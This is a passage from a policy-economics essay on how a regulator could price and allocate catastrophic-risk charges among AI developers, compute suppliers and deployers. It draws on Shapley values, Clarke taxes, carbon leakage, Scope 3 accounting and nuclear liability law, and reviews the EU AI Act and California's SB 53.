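The table gives the yearly fee for a developer without safeguards. A developer with safeguards pays nothing under any of the three methods.

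| Rivals without safeguards | Counterfactual fee | Shapley fee | Gross fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $0 | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| One | $0 | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| None | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |

An outcome is stable if no developer would gain by changing its own decision while the others keep theirs. Under counterfactual charging, "none safeguard" is stable because each developer already owes nothing and would have to spend $5 billion to safeguard. "All safeguard" is also stable because a developer that dropped its safeguards would owe $30 billion. No mixed outcome is stable. If only one developer is unsafe, it owes $30 billion and would gain by safeguarding, while either of the other two could drop its safeguards without owing anything.

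With Shapley or gross fees, an unsafe developer owes at least $10 billion whatever its rivals do, so all three developers adopt safeguards and none pays a fee. Overcounting, a serious problem in a gross budget, therefore costs the developers nothing here.

If safeguards instead cost $12 billion per developer, protecting all three models costs $36 billion, which is $6 billion more than the expected loss. Gross charging still makes everyone safeguard, because $12 billion is less than the $30 billion charge. Under Shapley charging, "none safeguard" is stable because three unsafe developers would each rather pay a $10 billion fee than spend $12 billion on safeguards. "All safeguard" is also stable, because the first developer to drop its safeguards would owe $30 billion. Counterfactual charging has the same two stable outcomes as before, so Shapley charging does no better than it when safeguards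 cost this much.

In the substitute case, Shapley charging always leads to full safeguarding when that is worth the money, which explains its advantage at the lower price. Suppose the developers' safeguard costs differ but sum to less than $30 billion. However many developers are still unsafe, their fees sum to $30 billion, which is more than safeguards for all of them would cost. At least one of them must have a fee above its cost, so it will adopt safeguards. The same reasoning applies to those that remain, until everyone is safe. However, Shapley charging can also keep safeguards in place when they aren't worth the money.

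The extra $6 billion is a waste only if a catastrophe would destroy less than $1.2 trillion, the loss at which the safeguards would just pay for themselves. Both that figure and the assumed $1 trillion seem far too low for human extinction. Also, a society with a 1% risk budget has already decided that a 3% risk is too much, even if removing it is expensive.

In 1971, Baumol and Oates proposed a way around this valuation problem in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*. They argued that because regulators can seldom measure marginal damage, they should choose a standard first and then set a tax that achieves it. A risk budget is such a standard. A regulator could charge $2 billion for each percentage point of gross risk, so that an unsafe developer in the substitute case would owe $6 billion and prefer to spend $5 billion on safeguards. A price on counterfactual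 risk, however high, would not lead the first developer to add safeguards.

Counterfactual charging does better in the other two cases. In the independent case, which suits Pigou's tax best, each developer's safeguards prevent a loss of about $10 billion, and all three fees are close to that amount. Developers adopt safeguards when they cost $5 billion but not when they cost $12 billion, which is the right decision both times.

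In the joint case, the risk disappears as soon as any one developer safeguards. The gross fee is zero, so no developer does. Under counterfactual charging, each developer owes $30 billion while all three are unsafe, so one safeguards and the other two then owe nothing. This works even if safeguards cost $12 billion, which is worth spending to prevent a $30 billion loss. Shapley charging fails at that price because no developer will spend $12 billion to avoid a $10 billion fee.

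### Moving from one stable outcome to the other

Pigou thought a temporary subsidy could "jerk the industrial system out of its present poise" and let it settle at a better position. A regulator could try this in the substitute case by paying two of the developers $5 billion each to install safeguards. The third would then face a counterfactual fee of $30 billion, so it would install safeguards too. The regulator could then end the subsidy, because the counterfactual fee would be enough to make all three keep their safeguards. Alternatively, it could charge gross fees until all three had installed safeguards, then switch to counterfactual fees.

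The good outcome is fragile, however. If one developer's safeguards fail for long enough, the other two are no longer charged for dropping theirs, much as in the earlier model of falling standards.

Sturm's *How to Fix a Coordination Failure* (2023) proposes a more permanent solution. In the simplest example, two workers choose between traditional work and an industry that is productive only if both join. A Pigouvian subsidy pays each worker for the benefit that joining brings to others already in the industry. If nobody is there, the subsidy is zero and nobody joins. Sturm's "super-Pigouvian" policy has people decide one after another and pays each for the full effect of their choice, including how it changes the choices that follow.

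This policy would charge the last of the three developers $30 billion for refusing to safeguard after the first two had done so. If the second refused, the third would have no reason to safeguard either, so society would suffer the $30 billion loss but save $5 billion on the third developer's safeguards. The second developer's fee for refusing is therefore $25 billion. The first developer's refusal would save the cost of the other two developers' safeguards, so its fee is $20 billion. All three fees exceed the $5 billion cost of safeguarding, so everyone safeguards.

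If safeguards cost each developer $12 billion, the first developer's fee falls to $30 billion minus $24 billion, or $6 billion. It refuses the safeguards, the others do the same, and society avoids spending $36 billion to prevent a $30 billion loss. The policy leads to the right outcome in both examples, which none of the three ordinary fees is certain to do.

It would be hard to run, though, because the regulator would need a fixed order of decisions, would have to announce fees for every possible sequence, and would have to know how each developer would respond. In Sturm's own test, a model of South Korea's drive into heavy industry in the 1970s, the gain over the worst outcome that Pigouvian policy allows was only about 2% of the industry's value added.

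### A tax on changing the outcome

The counterfactual charge closely resembles a tax that Edward Clarke devised for group decisions. Charges of zero do no harm under that tax. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains it with three voters who each state how much their preferred option is worth to them. Two of them value option A at $30 and $40, and the third values option B at $60, so A wins by $70 to $60.

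Each voter then pays only if their vote changed the result. Without the $30 voter, B would have won by $60 to $40, so that voter pays the $20 difference. The $40 voter pays $30 by the same calculation, and the supporter of B pays nothing. Exaggerating can't help a voter, because it either makes no difference or changes the result and makes them pay more than the change is worth to them.

A regulator using this tax could ask each developer what safeguards would cost it, and require everyone to install them if the total was below $30 billion, the public's loss without them. If three developers each truthfully answer $5 billion, all three must install them, and nobody pays the tax because no single answer changed the decision. If one developer falsely claimed $25 billion, the total would rise to $35 billion and the regulator would drop the requirement. The other two would save $10 billion while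 the public lost $30 billion, so the developer that lied would owe the $20 billion difference, which is more than the $5 billion it saved.

Unlike a counterfactual risk charge, this scheme has the regulator make one decision for everyone. Sturm notes that this is why schemes that require participants to share their private information with a central planner can easily avoid coordination failure.

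Even the Clarke tax can't prevent collusion, as Tideman and Tullock acknowledge. If two developers each falsely claim that safeguards would cost $40 billion, the regulator drops the requirement. Neither developer owes anything, because the other's claim was already above $30 billion and would have produced the same result alone.

### Charging everyone for the total

One argument for charges that sum to more than the harm comes from the economics of teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works. If they divide the output among themselves, each does all of their own extra work but receives only part of the benefit, so they tend to rely on one another's work. Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider run a payment scheme in which the payments don't have to sum to the output.

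For example, suppose a better filter would cost one AI developer $600 million and cut the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth $1 billion. If three developers split the bill for the total risk equally, the filter saves that developer only $333 million, so it won't buy the filter. It will buy the filter if each developer has to pay the whole bill, because it then saves the full $1 billion.

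*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) explains why no way of dividing a team's output among its members can deter all of them from slacking off. If output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked off, so the scheme has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of three working at the most efficient level, that takes total cuts of about three times the lost output. But if the members' pay always sums to the output, total pay can fall only by the amount lost.

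The theorem assumes that effort is hidden and can vary by tiny amounts. Effort isn't hidden from a regulator that can inspect each model's safeguards, which is how Shapley fees can sum to the total and still lead all three developers to safeguard. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the remedy doesn't generally work if the team members dislike risk.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985, published in a journal in 1988), Segerson applied Holmstrom's idea to farms whose fertiliser and soil wash into the same stream. The authorities can measure pollution in the stream but can't tell which farm it came from. Segerson's solution, now known as an ambient tax, charges every farm for all the pollution above a target. If three farms together exceed the target by 10 tonnes and each tonne does $100 of damage, each farm owes $1,000, so they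 pay $3,000 in total for $1,000 of damage. A farm that prevents one tonne saves $100, which equals the damage it prevents. Segerson also allowed for subsidies when pollution is below the target and fixed penalties when it is above.

Gross charging and an ambient tax both make every developer pay for the same harm, but a gross fee depends only on the developer's own model, while an ambient tax depends on the total risk. If all three developers in the substitute case are unsafe, each owes an ambient tax of $30 billion. A developer that safeguards alone spends $5 billion on safeguards and still owes $30 billion, because the total risk hasn't changed. So "none safeguard" is stable here too.

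The ambient tax and the counterfactual fee always give a single developer the same incentive, because the fee is the tax minus the cost of the risk that would exist without the developer, and the developer can't change that cost. Segerson's tax solves the problem of hidden effort but not that of interchangeable models. Segerson and Wu (2006) found that, even for farms, the design of the tax determines whether the cheapest way to meet the target is the only stable outcome.

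The two methods give the developers as a group very different incentives. With counterfactual fees, three unsafe developers pay nothing, and an agreement to safeguard together would cost each of them $5 billion. With an ambient tax, each pays $30 billion, so the same agreement would end the tax and save each of them a net $25 billion. Any one of them would even profit from paying $15 billion for all three sets of safeguards.

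A regulator who wanted the developers to cooperate would therefore prefer the ambient tax. But nobody can measure the total probability of an AI catastrophe the way authorities can measure pollution by sampling a stream. A mistake in the estimate would also count three times, once in each developer's bill.

### When the harm moves to someone who doesn't pay

The best economic argument for a lower charge rests on leakage, in which a tax drives harmful activity to rivals who don't pay it. Suppose a fourth developer, outside the regulator's reach, offers an equally dangerous model. Gross or Shapley fees would still make the other three spend $15 billion on safeguards, but attackers would use the fourth model and the risk would stay at 3%. The counterfactual fee would be zero, which would avoid that wasted spending.

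Leakage is often only partial, and a simple correction then reduces the fee in proportion:

fee = damage × (1 − leakage rate)

The leakage rate is the harm that reappears elsewhere divided by the harm that the taxed party stops causing. In the earlier example, attackers accounting for 64% of a developer's 3% risk could switch to another model, so the leakage rate is 64%. The fee falls from $30 billion to $10.8 billion, which is the counterfactual charge of 1.08% in dollars.

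If more than 100% of the harm reappeared elsewhere, the formula would give a negative fee, which is a subsidy. *The case for subsidizing harm* shows that subsidizing a harmful activity can be the best policy if the government can't properly tax a harmful substitute. An AI developer that draws users away from a much more dangerous rival might have a claim to such a subsidy.

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from carbon pricing. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies, whose estimates of the leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because cleaner technology spreads.) Discounting for leakage at the average rate would reduce a carbon tax of $100 a tonne to $73, so emitters would still pay most of it.

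Studies of what happened after carbon prices took effect have found less leakage. The review's combined estimate of the effect on international trade was close to zero, although heavy industry in Europe received generous free permits for much of the period. But it also found that companies moved investment to places without carbon pricing. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) did find such leakage in 14 manufacturing sectors across 49 countries. The median rate was about 3% but the average was 14%, because a few sectors and countries had much higher rates.

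AI misuse probably belongs with those extreme cases, because an attacker only has to download another model, whereas a steelmaker has to build a new plant to escape a carbon price. Electricity is a closer comparison because buyers can switch suppliers easily, and one modeling estimate put leakage from California's carbon market at 45%.

The main reply to the leakage argument is that regulators can extend the charge to more rivals. In the modelling studies, the leakage rate was nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional tenth of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. One study estimated that leakage from European climate policy through industrial competition would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined.

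Governments can also charge imports, which reduced leakage by about 8 points in the models. The European Union is replacing its free permits with a levy on imported steel, cement, aluminium and other goods, according to IISD's *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025). This moves Europe from the equivalent of a lower charge to wider coverage. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, in *The European Union's CBAM*, find little evidence of leakage and doubt that the levy will do much to reduce it, but they think it is encouraging other countries to adopt their own carbon prices.

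An AI regulator could similarly charge any company that wants to sell to its citizens, wherever the company is based. That would reach most commercial developers, but not one that gives its model away online. Partial coverage is also much less effective against AI misuse than against carbon emissions. A carbon scheme that covers 90% of emitters can still prevent most of the damage, but if AI models are perfect substitutes, leaving one uncovered prevents no misuse because people can switch to that model.

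Leakage to a rival justifies a discount only if the scheme can't charge that rival. An American AI developer might deserve a lower fee because of a foreign open model, but not because of an American competitor that owes the same fee.

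## Counting the same risk at the chip supplier, the developer and the deployer

Other companies besides developers contribute to the risk. A developer needs advanced chips, which it buys or rents through a cloud company, and many people use its models through a deployer, a company that builds a model into its own product or service. The companies in this supply chain depend on one another, unlike rival developers, which can be substitutes.

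Suppose that one chip supplier, one developer and one deployer together create a 3% risk, which disappears if any of them drops out. As in the earlier joint case, each company's counterfactual charge is the full 3%, so the charges sum to 9%. Counterfactual charging therefore overcounts risk along a supply chain, although it undercounts risk among rivals.

Under the strict formula for gross charging, every charge is zero, because no link could cause a catastrophe alone. A regulator could instead calculate each company's charge by assuming that only its rivals are absent and that its suppliers and customers remain. Each link's gross charge would then be 3%, and the charges would again add up to 9%.

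The counterfactual sum also depends on how many companies the regulator counts, even though the actual risk stays at 3%. The sum rises to 12% if the regulator also counts the firm that makes the chip-making machines, and falls to 3% if the three original companies merge.

### One compute provider and two developers

An industry can contain both rivals and supply chains. Suppose two developers, A and B, rent computing power from the same provider. Either developer's model alone is enough to create the full 3% risk, but neither can operate without the provider.

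| Company | Counterfactual charge | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | 3% | 2% |
| Developer A | 0% | 0.5% |
| Developer B | 0% | 0.5% |
| Sum | 3% | 3% |

If the provider stops, the whole risk disappears, but if A stops, B's model still poses it. In the Shapley calculation, the risk appears once the provider and at least one developer have arrived. The provider therefore adds the 3% whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. A adds it only when the order is provider, A, B.

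The counterfactual charges put the whole risk on the provider and none on the companies that built the models. A regulator who checked only the total would miss this, because the charges happen to sum to the right amount. The Shapley shares also put most of the risk on the provider, and its share grows with the number of developers. With ten developers, the provider's share would be about 2.73% and each developer's about 0.03%.

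If a second, interchangeable provider enters the market, all four companies have counterfactual and strict gross charges of zero, and each has a Shapley share of 0.75%. The real industry looks more like this version, because several cloud companies serve several developers.

A regulator can recover the 3% by calculating how much risk would disappear if either both developers or both providers were removed. Both calculations count the same risk, so the regulator has to choose one layer of the industry for its budget to avoid counting it twice.

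### Emissions that four companies report

Carbon accountants double-count along supply chains on purpose. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* explains the three scopes into which a company sorts its emissions:

- Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
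- Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from the production of its supplies to its customers' use of its products.

In one example, a power station supplies the electricity for an appliance. The emissions are scope 1 for the station's owner, scope 2 for the appliance's user, and scope 3 for both the manufacturer and the retailer. If the station emits 100 tonnes, the four companies report 400 tonnes between them.

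The GHG Protocol accepts this overlap in company reports because each company can reduce the emissions in a different way. The manufacturer can make a more efficient appliance, the retailer can stock efficient models, and the user can run the appliance less. Similarly, in an AI supply chain, a chip supplier could refuse customers with poor security, a developer could train its model to reject dangerous requests, and a deployer could watch for suspicious users. Reporting the full 3% to each of them is a useful warning of how much risk that company could help prevent.

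Adding up the warnings would be a mistake because, as with gross charges, the total could exceed the budget even when the industry's actual risk does not. The GHG Protocol likewise says that companies' scope 3 emissions should not be added together to find a region's total.

Some accountants think that even company reports shouldn't overlap like this. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* calls duplicate counting a problem that scope 3 inherited from life-cycle assessment, and argues that companies could report indirect emissions without it. It also objects that a company can report many years of a product's emissions under the year of a single transaction. Reporting risk this way would distort a yearly risk budget. If a batch of chips contributed to a 0.4% risk in each of five years, reporting all of it in the year of sale would show a 2% risk that year, twice the budget,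 and none afterwards.

A research group at the University of Sydney, ISA (2024), avoids double counting by splitting each impact equally between supplier and customer. A company keeps half of its own emissions and half of those its suppliers pass on to it, and passes the rest to its customers. If a chip factory emits 100 tonnes and sells everything to one developer, the factory keeps 50, the developer 25, the deployer 12.5 and the final customers the last 12.5. The method is harder to apply to catastrophic risk because the harm happens at the far end of the chain, when somebody uses a model. The regulator would have to apply the split in reverse for any of the risk to reach the chip supplier.

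Dividing a risk into shares that sum to the total can also give companies too little reason to reduce it. Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Double counting in supply chain carbon footprinting*, modelled emissions that depend on the joint efforts of several firms. They found that the firms make the optimal effort only if the accounts allocate more emissions than occur, even when the carbon tax equals the social cost of emissions. Holmstrom made a similar argument about teams. Double counting can therefore be useful for setting fees, but it would make a budget unusable because the charges would add up to more than the total risk.

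### Two countries and one reduction

Counting a reduction twice is more dangerous than counting a risk twice, because it makes the total look too low. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, a country can pay for emission cuts abroad and count them towards its own climate target. Suppose one country cuts its emissions from 110 to 100 million tonnes and sells that reduction to a country that emits 50 million. If both claim the cut, the seller reports 100 million tonnes and the buyer 40 million, so their reported total is 140 million tonnes although they emit 150 million.

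Countries prevent this with a corresponding adjustment. Under the UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021), the seller adds the transferred tonnes to its emissions balance, and the buyer subtracts the tonnes it uses. The seller then reports 110 million tonnes and the buyer 40 million. The two entries cancel out, so the sum is correct even if the seller exaggerated its baseline, although the buyer may then have paid for a reduction that never happened.

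ICAT's *Transparency for cooperative approaches under the Paris Agreement* (2026) explains that, since the 2024 climate summit in Baku, the seller has had to make its adjustment when the reduction is authorised, issued, transferred internationally, or used or cancelled, whichever comes first. This stops the seller from delaying the adjustment. But ICAT describes enforcement as limited, partly because countries are not required to correct inconsistencies.

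AI companies could make the same mistake with safeguards. Suppose a regulator charges a developer and a cloud company 1.5% each for a shared 3% risk, and they install a joint monitoring system that lowers the risk to 2%. If each deducts the full percentage point, their charges fall to 0.5% each and sum to 1%. The industry then appears to meet its 1% budget, although the actual risk is 2%. With a corresponding adjustment, the cloud company could deduct the full point only if the developer deducted nothing. The GHG Protocol similarly asks companies to agree by contract on a single owner for reductions that earn money or credits.

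Countries can make these adjustments because each starts with an inventory of the emissions within its borders. An AI regulator would first have to assign every risk to one company.

### Making the plant operator liable

Nuclear law assigns liability in advance to one party in the supply chain, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for damage from an accident there, whether or not it was at fault. Victims can't sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied the fuel. The operator usually can't recover its costs from suppliers either, unless a contract allows it.

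The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) gives two main reasons for channelling liability to the operator. Suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident, which leaves more of the limited insurance capacity for the operator. Channelling also avoids long lawsuits over who is liable. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, suppliers of fuel and equipment were also reluctant to deliver anything that might expose them to unlimited claims, and governments wanted to protect a young industry.

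India's experience with nuclear power supports the point about suppliers. Its 2010 nuclear liability law let a plant operator recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment, PRS Legislative Research explains. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, foreign vendors considered this risk commercially unviable, and an insurance pool set up in 2015 did little to reassure them. The SHANTI Act has now removed the operator's right to recover from suppliers, except where a contract provides for it.

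The main drawback of channelling is that suppliers have less reason to be careful. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, makes this criticism of the Indian reform. Faure (2016), in *Attribution of Liability*, explains more generally that companies that don't pay for the harm they cause lose an incentive to prevent it, unless regulation gives them another. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) alleged that General Electric, which designed the Fukushima reactor, knew of problems that contributed to the radiation leaks, and argued that operators should be able to sue negligent suppliers.

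The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* reports a Harvard study's counterargument that operators will choose the suppliers with the best reputations for safety. This holds only if operators have enough suppliers to choose from. AI developers have few sources of the most advanced chips, so they may have to accept whatever safety measures those suppliers offer.

Another drawback is that the conventions allow countries to cap the operator's liability. The IAEA explains the caps by saying that operators would struggle to insure an unlimited amount. In a commentary after Fukushima, Maastricht University argued for abolishing the caps so that operators face the full cost of an accident. With a similar cap on an AI fee, a developer would pay no more for a catastrophe that killed millions than for a far smaller one.

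In the United States, victims of a nuclear accident can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays, according to *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008). After the Three Mile Island accident, a single law firm represented the plant's operator, designer and builder. American operators also share the cost of large accidents, which gives them a financial interest in one another's safety. Under the 2005 rules, each operator had $300 million of its own cover. If damage exceeded that, operators would contribute up to about $100 million for each of the country's 104 licensed reactors, bringing the total to about $10.8 billion.

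Channelling removes double counting along a chain, but the regulator still has to decide how to charge rivals. When several operators are liable for the same damage, the Paris Convention generally makes them jointly and severally liable. If the damage involves nuclear material from several operators travelling in one vehicle, however, the Convention limits their combined liability to the highest amount that applies to any one of them. Applying this limit to gross charges would give the correct total of 3% in the substitute case, but only 1% in the independent case, about a third of the actual risk.

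### Where current AI law puts the duties

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both place most duties concerning catastrophic risk on the developer, so a regulator could charge the risk to the developer without changing much.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Deployers have duties mainly when they use AI for purposes the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring. Once those rules apply, a deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system.

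SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Like Meta's current framework, the law has no but-for test and requires only that a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives similar ones.

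| Link in the chain | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or cloud supplier | No duty to assess catastrophic risk | No duty to assess catastrophic risk |
| Original developer | Main duties | Main duties |
| Company that modifies the model | Main duties only after a very large modification | Main duties only if it uses enough computing power itself |
| Deployer | Duties mainly for high-risk uses | None merely for deploying another company's model |

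California came close to regulating compute providers too. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to verify the identity of certain customers and to be able to shut down their training runs.

The biggest gap is in the treatment of open-weight models that other people modify. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute. SB 53 has a similar gap because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself uses or intends to use.

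Counterfactual charging can miss the people who make a model dangerous if several of them could make the same change. Suppose an open model is harmless until someone removes its safeguards, and two people independently publish altered copies, either of which is enough to create the same 3% risk. The original developer's counterfactual charge is 3% and each modifier's is zero, as with the compute provider and its two customers. Charging the developer is reasonable if it could foresee the change, since it alone decided to release the weights. But the modifiers would face no charge, even though they deliberately made the model dangerous.

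The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that, under the Paris Convention, liability for stolen, lost or abandoned nuclear material stays with the operator that last had it, unless another operator has assumed it. An AI regulator could similarly leave the charge with the original developer until another company formally accepted it. But developers might then stop releasing open models, including useful ones, much as foreign vendors stayed away from Indian reactors.

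A developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction would still be hard to charge. When nuclear material comes from a country outside the Paris Convention, the operator that agreed to receive it becomes liable once it is loaded for transport, so that victims always have somebody to claim from. A regulator could similarly charge a domestic deployer that uses a foreign open model. This would cover ordinary businesses, but not an attacker who downloads the weights privately.

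The developer also isn't always the right company to charge. If a deployer connects a model to a power grid against the developer's instructions, the deployer has created a risk that the developer may know nothing about. The AI Act offers a partial precedent, because a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties.

A regulator could therefore keep a budget account and separately warn each company how much risk it could remove. The account would list each risk once, normally under the developer but under the deployer if the deployer created it. Nobody would add up the figures in the warnings. In the example with one compute provider and two developers, the account might list 1.5% for each developer and nothing for the provider. The provider's warning would still be 3%, because only the provider could remove the whole risk by acting alone.
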